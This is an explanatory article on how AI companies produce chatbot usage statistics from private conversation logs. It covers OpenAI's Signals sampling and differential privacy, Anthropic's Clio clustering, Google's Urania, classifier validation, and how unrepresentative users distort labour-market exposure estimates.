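# Measuring what people do with chatbots by running classifiers on private conversation logs

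## What chatbot usage statistics are and how they are produced

A chatbot usage statistic is a published figure on what people do with a chatbot, such as the share of messages about work or the share of conversations about health. AI companies publish most of these figures because they hold the records of what users type. They use a classifier, a program that assigns a category to each message or conversation, and their employees see only the totals. In most recent studies, the classifier is a language model following written instructions.

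OpenAI released a large set of ChatGPT usage statistics on October 26, 2026. In this release, 32.2% of consumer messages in September 2026 were related to work, down from 51.6% in July 2024, as Rijo reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). The September figure comes from running a classifier on a sample of 1,000,000 messages. The sample covers plans that individuals manage themselves and excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the data therefore likely underrepresent business and technical use.

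### From a log to a published figure

Chatbot usage statistics are produced from conversation logs, the stored records of what users typed and what the chatbot answered. A company can attach other details to these logs. OpenAI's files break messages down by month, subscription plan, country (based on the IP address of each request), declared age, and the gender typically associated with the user's first name.

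Chat logs have no field for the user's purpose. Someone who asks for a more polite version of an email rarely says whether it is for a client or a landlord. Any figure on work use is therefore inferred from the text. OpenAI tells readers in the README file for the first release to treat such categories as inferred rather than self-reported.

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, together with that README, sets out how the company gets from the log to a percentage:

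1. ChatGPT's systems store the messages and answers.
2. OpenAI draws a random sample of messages from each month. It leaves out some users, such as those who declined to have their data used for training, and applies weights so that each day counts in proportion to its real traffic.
3. An internal language-model tool deletes personal details from the text, and the pipeline cuts the link between the message and the account.
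4. A classifier reads each message, with some of the earlier conversation as context, and picks a category from a fixed list, the taxonomy. Topic, intent and work each have their own instructions.
5. A program adds up the weighted labels. It then adds a little random noise to the counts, so that the totals reveal almost nothing about any one message (a technique known as differential privacy), and converts them into shares.
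6. OpenAI rounds the shares and posts them as spreadsheets. In the October 2026 release it withheld any cell with 100 or fewer weighted messages.

For a simple random sample of a million messages, the margin of error from sampling on the headline figure of 32.2% is about a tenth of a percentage point. The figure can change by whole points depending on whose messages are included, which unit the company counts, how it defines work and how often the classifier is wrong.

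### Why companies use classifiers

The most obvious reason to use classifiers instead of human readers is volume. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's summary *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Even a sample is too much for human readers. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 347 eight-hour days to answer a single question about each message in one month of OpenAI's current sample. Machine labour is cheap by comparison. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, built its own analysis system, Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, put the cost of running it over 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

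They also had reasons other than cost. Users tell chatbots sensitive things about themselves and their employers, so a company that had staff read the conversations would be intruding on its users. The reading is also repetitive and sometimes distressing. Tamkin and colleagues describe a further problem, which classifiers don't solve. Usage data can show competitors who a company's customers are, which gives the company a commercial reason not to publish figures that the public would benefit from seeing.

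Researchers can also measure chatbot use by surveying people. Before OpenAI opened its internal data to researchers in 2025, estimates of ChatGPT use relied on self-reported surveys, according to the Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *OpenAI's First Study On ChatGPT Usage*. Survey answers can be inaccurate because few people could say what fraction of last month's messages concerned their job, and some will not mention that they asked a chatbot about a rash or a divorce. But surveys let researchers ask about things a log doesn't show, such as why someone wanted an email rewritten. They can also cover every chatbot a person uses, while a company's log covers only its own product.

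### What the figures count

A message is one prompt sent by a user. A conversation contains one or more messages and the chatbot's answers. In practice, a user is an account, and companies usually add an activity condition. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), for example, counts a user as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month.

The 32.2% is a share of messages, not the share of users who use ChatGPT for work. The share of users could be much higher or lower, because a person who sends fifty messages a day counts fifty times as much as a person who sends one. Messages are also easy to confuse with conversations. When the data was first released, Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) described the source as 100,000 conversations. OpenAI's README gives 100,000 messages in each of 18 months, and the company's methodology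 page uses both "messages" and "conversations" for the same sample.

Prevalence is the true share of messages, conversations or users that belong to a category. The reported share is the share that the classifier assigns to that category, before any correction for its errors. The 32.2% figure is a reported share. Nobody can observe prevalence in millions of unread messages, so researchers test the classifier on a validation set, a smaller sample that people have labelled. That sample has to come from conversations that people are allowed to read. OpenAI took its validation set from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. Anthropic ran one of its tests on almost 20,000 synthetic transcripts with known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them correctly.

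Suppose that people and a classifier each label the same 100 messages (the numbers are invented):

| | Classifier: work | Classifier: not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: work | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| People: not work | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

If the people are right, prevalence is 30% and the reported share is 31%. Sensitivity is the fraction of true work messages that the classifier labels as work, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Specificity is the fraction of the other messages that it leaves out, here 63 of 70, or 90%. The classifier got 13 labels wrong, but its reported share is only one percentage point too high because the 6 work messages it missed nearly cancel the 7 other messages it wrongly added. An accurate total therefore doesn't show that the individual labels are accurate, and the same classifier could be far off on a different mix of messages.

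Cohen's kappa measures how well two labellers agree once chance agreement is taken out. In the table they agree on 87 messages of 100. Two labellers who handed out labels at random, but in the same proportions as these two, would agree on 57.6% of messages:

0.30 × 0.31 + 0.70 × 0.69 = 0.576

Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most there could have been:

(0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) ≈ 0.69

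A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Kappa corrects for chance because a useless classifier can have high raw agreement. If people labeled 70 of 100 messages "not work", a classifier that gave every message that label would agree with them on 70 messages, but its kappa would be 0.

Researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity by assuming the human labels are correct. Kappa measures agreement between two labellers without assuming either is correct, so it can also be used to compare two people. If two careful readers often disagree about whether a message is about work, the problem is with the category, and a better classifier will not fix it.

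### How the statistics developed

Alongside the surveys, the earliest large evidence on real conversations came from public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) and WildChat (2024) each hold about a million conversations from websites that gave people access to language models. Their users were not typical. Tamkin and colleagues compared the collections with Claude's traffic and found that coding was common in all of them, at 15 to 25% of conversations. But WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what the models could and would do.

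In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that groups similar conversations and shows analysts descriptions of the groups instead of the text. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reported that web and mobile app development made up over 10% of a million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude, teaching and learning more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. In February 2025, the company published the first Anthropic Economic Index, which matched Claude conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their activities. Also in 2025, Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft matched conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to O*NET activities, and a Google team proposed Urania, a method for summarising chatbot logs under differential privacy.

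In OpenAI's first large study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of consumer use. The number of work messages still more than tripled between June 2024 and July 2025, but the number of other messages grew about eightfold, according to the summary in *What ChatGPT Users Want*. A share can fall while the underlying count grows, and this caution also applies to the 32.2%.

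In February 2026 OpenAI turned the one-off study into a regular series, OpenAI Signals. Version 1.0 used 100,000 messages a month, from July 2024 to December 2025. Version 3.0, released in October 2026, raised the monthly sample from 300,000 to 1,000,000 messages and extended the series to September 2026. This version also covers 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026).

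OpenAI restated the earlier months using the larger sample, and the new figures differ from the old ones. Rijo points out that the 2025 study put non-work messages at 53% in June 2024, whereas the restated series puts them at 48.4% in July 2024. The actual share probably did not fall by almost five points in a month, so trends are more reliable when all the points come from one release.

### Who uses the figures

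In the report that launched Signals, OpenAI (2026) says it is intended for workers and job seekers who want to know which skills will matter, educators redesigning courses, researchers, journalists and policymakers. The company suggests that uneven adoption across regions could guide public investment, and that growth in work use could change governments' training priorities. Economists can match the O*NET activities to other data on jobs. The consumer figures are a poor fit for some of these purposes. A labour ministry that wants to know how much office work now runs through ChatGPT learns little from the 32.2% consumer work share, because it excludes employees on enterprise accounts. That share also falls when a firm moves its staff from personal plans to an enterprise account, even if nobody works differently.

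Advertisers also read these statistics. OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT that reach only Free and Go users, and Rijo reports that in September 2026 about three-quarters of messages on Free and 57.6% of those on Go were unrelated to work. Axios had already observed in February that the move towards personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business. OpenAI therefore has a commercial interest in how its classifier separates work messages from the rest.

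Companies also use these methods on their own logs for safety work, most of which does not produce published statistics. In September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, and the pattern was visible only across accounts. Anthropic removed the accounts. For such work, it allows a restricted group of safety staff to trace a suspicious cluster to the individual accounts behind it.

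## Whose conversations are in the data

The 32.2% work share describes adults who use ChatGPT on a personal account and have not told OpenAI to keep their conversations out of training. It may not hold for other people, who may use chatbots differently.

### How OpenAI draws its sample

The monthly sample in Signals grew from 100,000 messages in version 1.0 to 1,000,000 in version 3.0. In the method OpenAI described for version 1.0, the messages come from an intermediate table that is itself a sample of the complete logs. The fraction of messages that went into this table has changed over time.

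OpenAI corrects for this by giving each day a weight. Suppose the table holds one in ten of Monday's messages but only one in fifteen of Tuesday's. An unweighted draw would contain too many Monday messages, so each Tuesday message counts 1.5 times as much. OpenAI calls the effect minor, and in version 1.0 no weight was above 1.5. The weights balance only the days, not the mix of ages, countries or jobs.

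Every message in the table has the same chance of selection. For the 2025 study, the researchers sampled conversations first and then picked a message from each, so a conversation with sixty messages was no more likely to be included than a conversation with one. OpenAI says the new method causes some differences in the reported shares. That may be one reason the study and Signals give different figures for mid-2024.

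The larger sample helps most with small groups. A country that sends 1% of the messages had about 1,000 messages in each monthly sample in version 1.0 and has about 10,000 now. If about 32% of that country's messages are work-related, the margin of error for that share falls from 2.9 percentage points to 0.9.

### What OpenAI leaves out

Signals covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. The table lists what OpenAI excludes and how each exclusion probably changes the figures, compared with all use of OpenAI's models. Most of these effects are inferred, because the excluded messages have no published labels.

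| Left out | Probable effect on the published shares |
|---|---|
| Enterprise and education plans | Work and study too low |
| Codex | Programming and work too low, increasingly so over time |
| API traffic (requests from other companies' software) | Work and automated tasks too low |
| People under 18 | Homework too low, work slightly too high |
| Users who opted out of training | Sensitive topics and confidential work probably too low |
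| Deleted accounts and conversations | Sensitive topics probably too low |
| Deactivated or banned accounts | Spam and misuse too low |

OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that leaving out Codex and its business and education products understates total workplace and educational use. It also thinks Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% of messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Some of that fall is probably due to people moving to Codex. A programmer who switches from pasting code into ChatGPT to using Codex disappears from both the programming share and the work share, but may be using AI more than before. Anthropic (2026) observed a similar shift in its own data in March,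 with coding tasks moving from its chat product, Claude.ai, to its API.

The effect of the training opt-out is harder to judge. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, so the sample consists of people who kept the default setting. Those who change it may have more sensitive things to discuss. In a small interview study of students, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), two participants mentioned opting out of training to protect sensitive information, and two mentioned deleting their chat histories. Interviews with a few students can't show how common this is, but if other users do the same, the sample contains too few conversations about health, relationships and confidential business.

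Deleted accounts probably matter less. OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). That is about 0.1% of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week by July 2025. OpenAI also excludes individual conversations that people deleted, according to its methodology page for version 1.0, but the count of requests doesn't show how many there were.

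Deletions and opt-outs can also change the figures for past months. If OpenAI restated the series using the exclusions as they stood in October 2026, someone who closed an account that summer would be missing from the 2024 data too. The figures for the early months would then cover only the early users who had kept their accounts and not opted out.

OpenAI relies on users to declare their age. The sample contains accounts with a declared age of at least 18, so it can include a fifteen-year-old who entered a false birth year.

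### Anthropic's two channels and the traffic nobody keeps

Anthropic also samples business traffic. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude.ai as capturing consumer use and the API that Anthropic runs itself as capturing mostly business use. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found that 77% of API use followed automation patterns, in which the user hands over a whole task, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. The API also had more coding and office administration than Claude.ai, and less education and writing. An overall figure for "how people use Claude" would therefore depend on how many conversations came from each channel.

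The sampling period also matters, because an exam period or a product launch can affect one week's figures much more than a month's. Anthropic's March 2026 report used 1 million conversations from the two channels between February 5 and 12, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled at a higher rate and published monthly figures, with separate results for chat, the API and Cowork, its agent for office work. For a 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic used a narrower sample of only Free, Pro and Max conversations, leaving out Team, Enterprise and API customers, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*.

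Some traffic cannot be in any sample because the company never stores it. OpenAI offers eligible API customers an arrangement under which it keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that the organisations it works with handle financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research. If customers with such material choose this arrangement more often than others, statistics from the remaining API logs will understate AI use in finance and medicine.

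In the same announcement, OpenAI previewed a system that checks these customers' content for misuse and reports only limited signals, such as the type of activity. A company could in principle count topics the same way, but OpenAI presents the system only as a safety measure.

### Why a larger sample does not fix this

A larger sample reduces random sampling error but not the error from leaving people out, which depends on how much of the traffic is missing and how much it differs from the rest.

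error = fraction of messages left out × (share among the sampled − share among those left out)

Suppose that enterprise accounts send 20% of all ChatGPT messages and that 90% of those messages are about work (both numbers are invented). The work share across all accounts would be:

0.80 × 32.2% + 0.20 × 90% ≈ 43.8%

The consumer figure would then be 11.6 points too low as an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. Classifying more consumer messages would make the figure look more precise without reducing this error. The margin of error from sampling is about 0.3 points with 100,000 messages and about 0.1 with a million. Even if OpenAI classified every consumer message ever sent, leaving no sampling error, the figure would still be 11.6 points too low.

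Chatterji and colleagues make a better argument from size. ChatGPT has far more users than the products in earlier studies, so they expect its data to represent the average chatbot user more closely. This argument depends on the number of users, so sampling more messages wouldn't strengthen it. It is reasonable for questions about people who use chatbots but much weaker for questions about workers, because many workers rarely or never use one.

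### From users to the workforce

Economists have started to use conversation logs to study workers. They score each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could take over or assist with, and then test whether employment changed more in occupations with higher scores. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) examined how logs from an unrepresentative set of users affect this test.

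Their model starts from a ratio for each occupation, which they call ψ:

ψ = occupation's share of the platform's conversations / occupation's share of employment

A ratio of 1 means that the occupation is as common on the platform as in the workforce. The score that researchers get from the logs is then:

measured exposure = ψ × true exposure + task selection + noise

Task selection arises because people may bring an unusual mix of their tasks to the chatbot. An accountant might ask about spreadsheet formulas every day and never about meeting clients. The distortion would matter less if ψ were unrelated to true exposure, but the occupations most common on the platforms also tend to be the ones whose tasks suit AI best.

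These are some of the shares that Yin and Ogut give, in percent, with Claude data from February 2026:

| Occupational group | US employment | Claude.ai | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4 | 32.3 | 51.7 |
| Education and library | 5.8 | 13.5 | 3.1 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

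On Claude.ai, the ratio ψ is about 9.5 for computer and mathematical occupations and about 0.08 for food preparation. Yin and Ogut report that ψ varies by a factor of 72 across 22 occupational groups, but the rounded Claude.ai shares in their table imply a factor of about 420. The exact factor is therefore uncertain, but the imbalance is very large either way.

The occupations in this table come from the content of the conversations. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task in O*NET and does not know the user's job, so a student who asks for help with a programming assignment adds to the share of computer occupations. The ratio therefore depends on both who the users are and what they ask about, although Yin and Ogut treat it as a measure of the user base.

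To see how much the source of the logs matters, one study tested whether people in occupations more exposed to AI became less likely to have a job after 2022, changing only the exposure score between runs. It used 13.1 million American Community Survey records from 2015 to 2024. Ten scores came from Claude.ai, Anthropic's API and Microsoft Copilot. Among the eight that were not reweighted, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points. The smallest and largest falls both came from Claude.ai data, the smallest from the first release, in December 2024, and the largest from the February 2026 release.

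A second type of score multiplies the conversation data by ratings of what AI can do. With this score, the estimate moved the other way over the same releases, from 0.11 points to 0.08. A researcher using the same company's logs could therefore find that the link between exposure and job losses was growing or shrinking, depending on the score.

Yin and Ogut also compared Anthropic's two channels, using the composite score. In each of three releases, exposure was associated with lower employment when based on Claude.ai and higher employment when based on the API. They attribute the difference to the channels' users, since the models, the classifier and the ratings were the same. The evidence for a reversal is weak, because none of the positive API estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, and when they used the API's conversation shares without the ratings, the estimates were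 negative, like those for Claude.ai. The channels also differ in more than their users, because a company's software can send the same kind of request thousands of times a day.

### Reweighting and its assumption

Yin and Ogut then tried to remove the imbalance by dividing each occupation's score by ψ, so that each occupation counted by its share of employment instead of its share of conversations. For the composite, the estimated fall in employment shrank by 93%, from 0.139 points to 0.010, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. For Copilot, it shrank by 42%, from 0.191 to 0.110, and remained significant. Copilot's mix of occupations was the closest to the workforce, so their model predicts a smaller change in its estimate.

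Reweighting also changed the ranking of occupations. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries were near the top before, and customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers took the top places afterwards. In a simulation of a $10 billion retraining fund, $3.87 billion went to well-paid occupations in which most workers have degrees when the money was allocated by the original ranking. Under the reweighted ranking, that money shifted towards middle-wage jobs.

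Some of the 93% reduction may come from badly measured scores for occupations that rarely appear in the logs, rather than from removing the imbalance. Dividing by ψ also divides the noise by ψ, which makes the noise fifty times larger for an occupation with a ratio of 0.02. Random noise in an explanatory variable usually pulls its estimated effect towards zero.

Reweighting cannot correct for task selection, so Yin and Ogut give a range instead of a single corrected number. For the composite, the range is 0.01 to 0.14 points lower employment. In a separate test on official employment projections, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with projected growth 0.38 to 0.70 points lower over ten years.

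These ranges contain the true value only if selection within occupations works in the same direction as selection between them. For example, if programmers are overrepresented on a platform, the tasks they bring to it must also lean towards those that AI handles well. If programmers instead do their most AI-suited work in a coding agent and bring the rest to the chatbot, the true value could lie outside the range.

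Nobody can test this assumption directly yet, because no representative data source records how workers divide their time among O*NET tasks. Yin and Ogut show that workers in occupations with high ratios also report more AI use in a survey, but this only compares occupations with each other, and selection within occupations may well be large. When they repeated the employment analysis for five releases of Claude data, reweighting removed 51% of the variation between releases. They attribute the rest to changes in the tasks people brought to Claude or to differences in classification.

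None of the estimates reliably measures what AI has done to jobs. Six of the ten scores were already associated with different employment trends before 2022. The relevant finding for usage statistics is how much the results change when only the logs change.

The correction also works only for scores that combine conversation shares with other information, such as the ratings in the composite. Dividing a plain conversation share by ψ just gives the occupation's share of employment. To adjust the 32.2% to represent all workers, a researcher would need to know the message senders' occupations, and would still have no data on people who do not use ChatGPT.

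### When the users change

The mix of users also changes over time, which can change the share of messages about a topic even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users who each send the same number of messages, and half of each user's messages are about work. Then another 100 people join who each send just as many messages, but only 20% of theirs are about work. If the original users don't change what they do, the share of messages about work still falls from 50% to 35%.

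Researchers can separate the two by grouping users into cohorts by sign-up date. If newcomers explain the change, the share should stay about the same within each cohort. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the growth in non-work messages occurred within cohorts. The longer people had been using ChatGPT, the more of their messages were not about work. Newcomers with different interests therefore explain less than a third of the growth during the study, which ended in mid-2025.

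A cohort's makeup also changes over time. People who used ChatGPT mainly for work may leave, or their employer may give them an enterprise account. Their work messages then disappear from the consumer data, so a larger share of the cohort's remaining messages is personal even if nobody's interests have changed. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same accounts over time and know which users had moved to another product.

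The user base has kept changing since then. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of messages from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, and the share from users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%, according to Rijo. Over the same period, the work share fell by 19.4 points. The change in age can explain only a small part of that drop. Even if the work share were 50 points higher among young adults than among everyone else, which is implausible, their smaller share of messages would lower the overall work share by about 4.4 points. The same calculation for first names gives at most 4.8 points. Changes that OpenAI's files don't break down, such as shifts in users' occupations or a move to enterprise accounts and Codex, could matter more.

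Anthropic's trends have the same problem. Anthropic (2025) reported that over eight months educational tasks on Claude.ai rose from 9.3% to 12.4% of use, and that conversations in which people delegated a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. It noted that in the same period the models had improved, the product had gained features and the consumer base had broadened. Any of these could have contributed. The share of Claude.ai conversations in computer and mathematical occupations rose from 28% in the first release to 36% in the third, after the launch of the coding agent Claude Code, and was 32% in the fifth. Yin and Ogut see this mainly as a change in who used Claude and for what, but the models also changed between releases.

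Dropout can also distort comparisons between new and experienced users at a single point in time. PPC Land reported that in Anthropic's March 2026 data, people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users, even after adjusting for the task, model, country and use case. They may have learned to use it better, or people who got poor results may have given up in the first few months, leaving mostly those for whom Claude worked well from the start.

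## How logs are analysed without people reading them

After sampling conversations, a company has to turn the private text into totals. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, finds topics that nobody chose in advance, whereas OpenAI counts messages in a fixed list of categories. The two methods carry different privacy risks because Clio's written topic descriptions can reveal details that a count cannot.

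### How Clio groups conversations

For research on usage, Clio works through these steps, as Tamkin and colleagues describe them:

1. Clio records several attributes of each conversation. A simple program counts the messages, while a small language model identifies the language and summarises the user's request in at most two sentences. The instructions tell the model to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and all other proper nouns.
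2. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share few words.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats this until the clusters settle.
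4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs both minimums because one person could have a hundred conversations about the same rare illness.
5. A larger language model names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside, so that the name reflects what sets the cluster apart.
6. A language model rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes clusters that contain private information.
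7. A model proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to the best match. In their cost estimate for 100,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues assume 1,000 clusters, grouped into 100 broader categories and then into 10 at the top.

Private information here includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Clio needs several layers of protection because the model doesn't always follow its instructions. In one published example, a user asked how to make a father character for a Minecraft mod. The summary included "Minecraft" even though the model was told to leave out proper nouns, but the cluster name mentioned only video game development.

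Tamkin and colleagues keep the number of clusters secret because abusers could use it to estimate how large a coordinated campaign could grow before it appeared as a separate cluster. They don't give the minimum cluster size either.

Anthropic applies these rules only to research. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, the company uses a different version of Clio for safety work that skips the minimum sizes and the privacy check.

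### How well Clio works

Clio scored 94% accuracy in its main test, but the task was easier than the one it normally performs. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped the conversations into small clusters itself, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 correct topics, which the researchers had given it. Random guessing would have scored 5%. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a separate set of conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics, it was 84%.

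In normal use, nobody gives Clio the correct topics. When it also had to generate the top-level categories, the results were mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

Claude also wrote the test conversations, which may be tidier than real ones. Reviewers then read 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations with several topics, where the model left out some of the requests. In a separate check of 183 clusters, about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

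Even with accurate summaries, the size of a cluster is a poor estimate of how common a topic is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to estimate percentages, and it uses the clusters to see what each category contains.

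Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy layers with an automated auditor, a language model that rates text on the 1-to-5 scale. A rating of 1 or 2 means the text could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation.

| Stage | Share rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
| Raw conversations | about 10% |
| Summaries | about 1.5% |
| Cluster descriptions | none found |

The paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations in its text but 25,000 in a list of runs. The auditor correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. The researchers made the private examples by inserting invented personal details into ordinary cluster descriptions. The test therefore measures how well the auditor spots details in the text, but not what someone could work out by combining a description with what they already know about a person.

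In 2026, Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from a set of clusters it was about to publish. With two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, they could not identify any users. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. The result is encouraging, though a more determined or better-informed team might still identify users.

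### OpenAI's route

OpenAI uses a program to remove personal details from the text before its classifiers label it, which can make the labels less accurate. If the program deletes a client's name from a request to rewrite an email, it may remove the only clue that the email is about work.

The program can also miss identifying information. It can easily delete a phone number, but a phrase such as "the only dentist in our village" identifies one person without naming them. OpenAI limits this risk by publishing only counts for categories that it chose beforehand, so no phrase from a message can appear in a table of topics.

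The Signals tables have no breakdown by occupation or education. For the 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues analysed occupation and education in a data clean room, a restricted computing environment where researchers can run calculations on combined datasets but take out only aggregate results. They could, for example, compare the share of work messages across occupations without opening any one person's record. A clean room does not add noise by itself. Its protection depends on which results researchers may take out and how many people each result must cover.

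### How the noise in Signals works

Even a table of counts can reveal information about a single message. Someone who knew whether every message but one belonged to a category could use the exact total to work out whether the last one did too. Differential privacy prevents this by limiting how much any single record can affect the published results.

Imagine that OpenAI produced its tables twice, once with a particular message in the data and once without it. For any set of possible results, the guarantee is:

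probability with the message ≤ e^ε × probability without the message + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

In the data dictionary for version 1.0, OpenAI sets ε to 2 and δ to 1/N, where N is the number of messages that users in the sample sent during the period. Ignoring δ, including one message in the data can make a result at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a message was in the data could, in the worst case, become about 88% sure after seeing the tables, but the tables would reveal much less about most messages.

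The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, the most that one message can change the counts. The same message can appear in several tables, such as those for topic, work and age group. OpenAI lists 24 sets of tables but counts 21, because some cover only India and others only the United States. Within each set, a message falls into one cell at most, with a weight of no more than 1.5. The sensitivity (Δ) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

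Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87

The figure of 21 looks slightly higher than necessary. Eleven of the 24 sets are global, nine cover only India and four cover only the United States, so a message from India can appear in at most 20. Using 20 would lower the sensitivity to 6.71, so OpenAI is adding a little more noise than it needs to.

OpenAI then looks for a standard deviation (σ) that satisfies:

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

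For each count, a program draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ and adds it to the count. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If N were 100,000, σ would be about 13.7 messages. In a monthly sample of 100,000, this would typically change the overall work share by about 0.01 percentage points, compared with a sampling margin of about 0.3 points.

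The real noise should be even smaller. An outsider can't tell whether a particular message was in the sample, and this uncertainty provides some privacy of its own. OpenAI therefore uses a larger epsilon within the sample:

ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s)

Here s is the fraction of messages sampled. If OpenAI sampled one message in 100, an epsilon of about 6.5 within the sample would give an overall epsilon of 2. The calculation also divides δ by s.

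These values are for version 1.0 and may no longer apply. OpenAI released version 3.0 with its own data dictionary and many more breakdowns. If ε is still 2, the extra tables require more noise, but the sensitivity grows only with the square root of the number of tables, so four times as many tables would double it. The noise in the largest cells would still be a smaller share of the count, because those cells now contain about ten times as many messages.

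### Protecting a message or a person

OpenAI's guarantee covers one message, but a person may send hundreds in a month. If someone sends ten about a divorce, the general limit for the ten together is an epsilon of 20. That is too high to give useful protection, because it would allow a result to become about 485 million times as likely as it would be without those messages.

To protect all of a person's messages together, OpenAI would have to cap how many messages each user can contribute and add enough noise to hide all of them. If the cap were ten and all ten messages fell in the same cells, the sensitivity would be ten times as high. At the same epsilon and delta, σ would rise from about 14 messages to about 137. The share of work messages across all users would hardly change, but many figures for small countries and rare topics would be too noisy to use.

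Random sampling makes the weaker guarantee less worrying in practice. With 2.5 billion messages a day, a monthly sample of 100,000 contains about one message in 750,000, so hardly anyone would have two messages in the same sample, let alone ten. But the published guarantee doesn't rule out several messages from one person, and the larger samples in later versions make that more likely.

Researchers at Microsoft kept each person's conversations together to study how users change over time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Bing Copilot across 812,650 conversations. Software removed details such as email addresses and financial information, and each user had an anonymised identifier. The researchers stored and classified the data in secure computing environments and reported only figures that covered more than 200 users.

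In the linked histories, individual users changed their habits very little, while the average for all users changed about three times as much because newcomers behaved differently. Researchers could not have learned this from unlinked messages. A linked history also contains far more clues about a person than one message does, so a breach of Microsoft's dataset would do more harm than a breach of OpenAI's sample.

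### Formal guarantees for written summaries

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions, so nobody can express it as a mathematical guarantee. Google researchers designed Urania to provide one for written summaries. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, changed each stage at which private text could reach the output:

- The clustering algorithm adds noise and releases only the centre of each cluster, not the list of conversations in it.
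- A program adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those below a threshold.
- A language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
- A program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
- A language model writes the description from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the description is never given a conversation, so it can't repeat a user's name or the details of their illness, even if a user's message contains instructions to reveal information.

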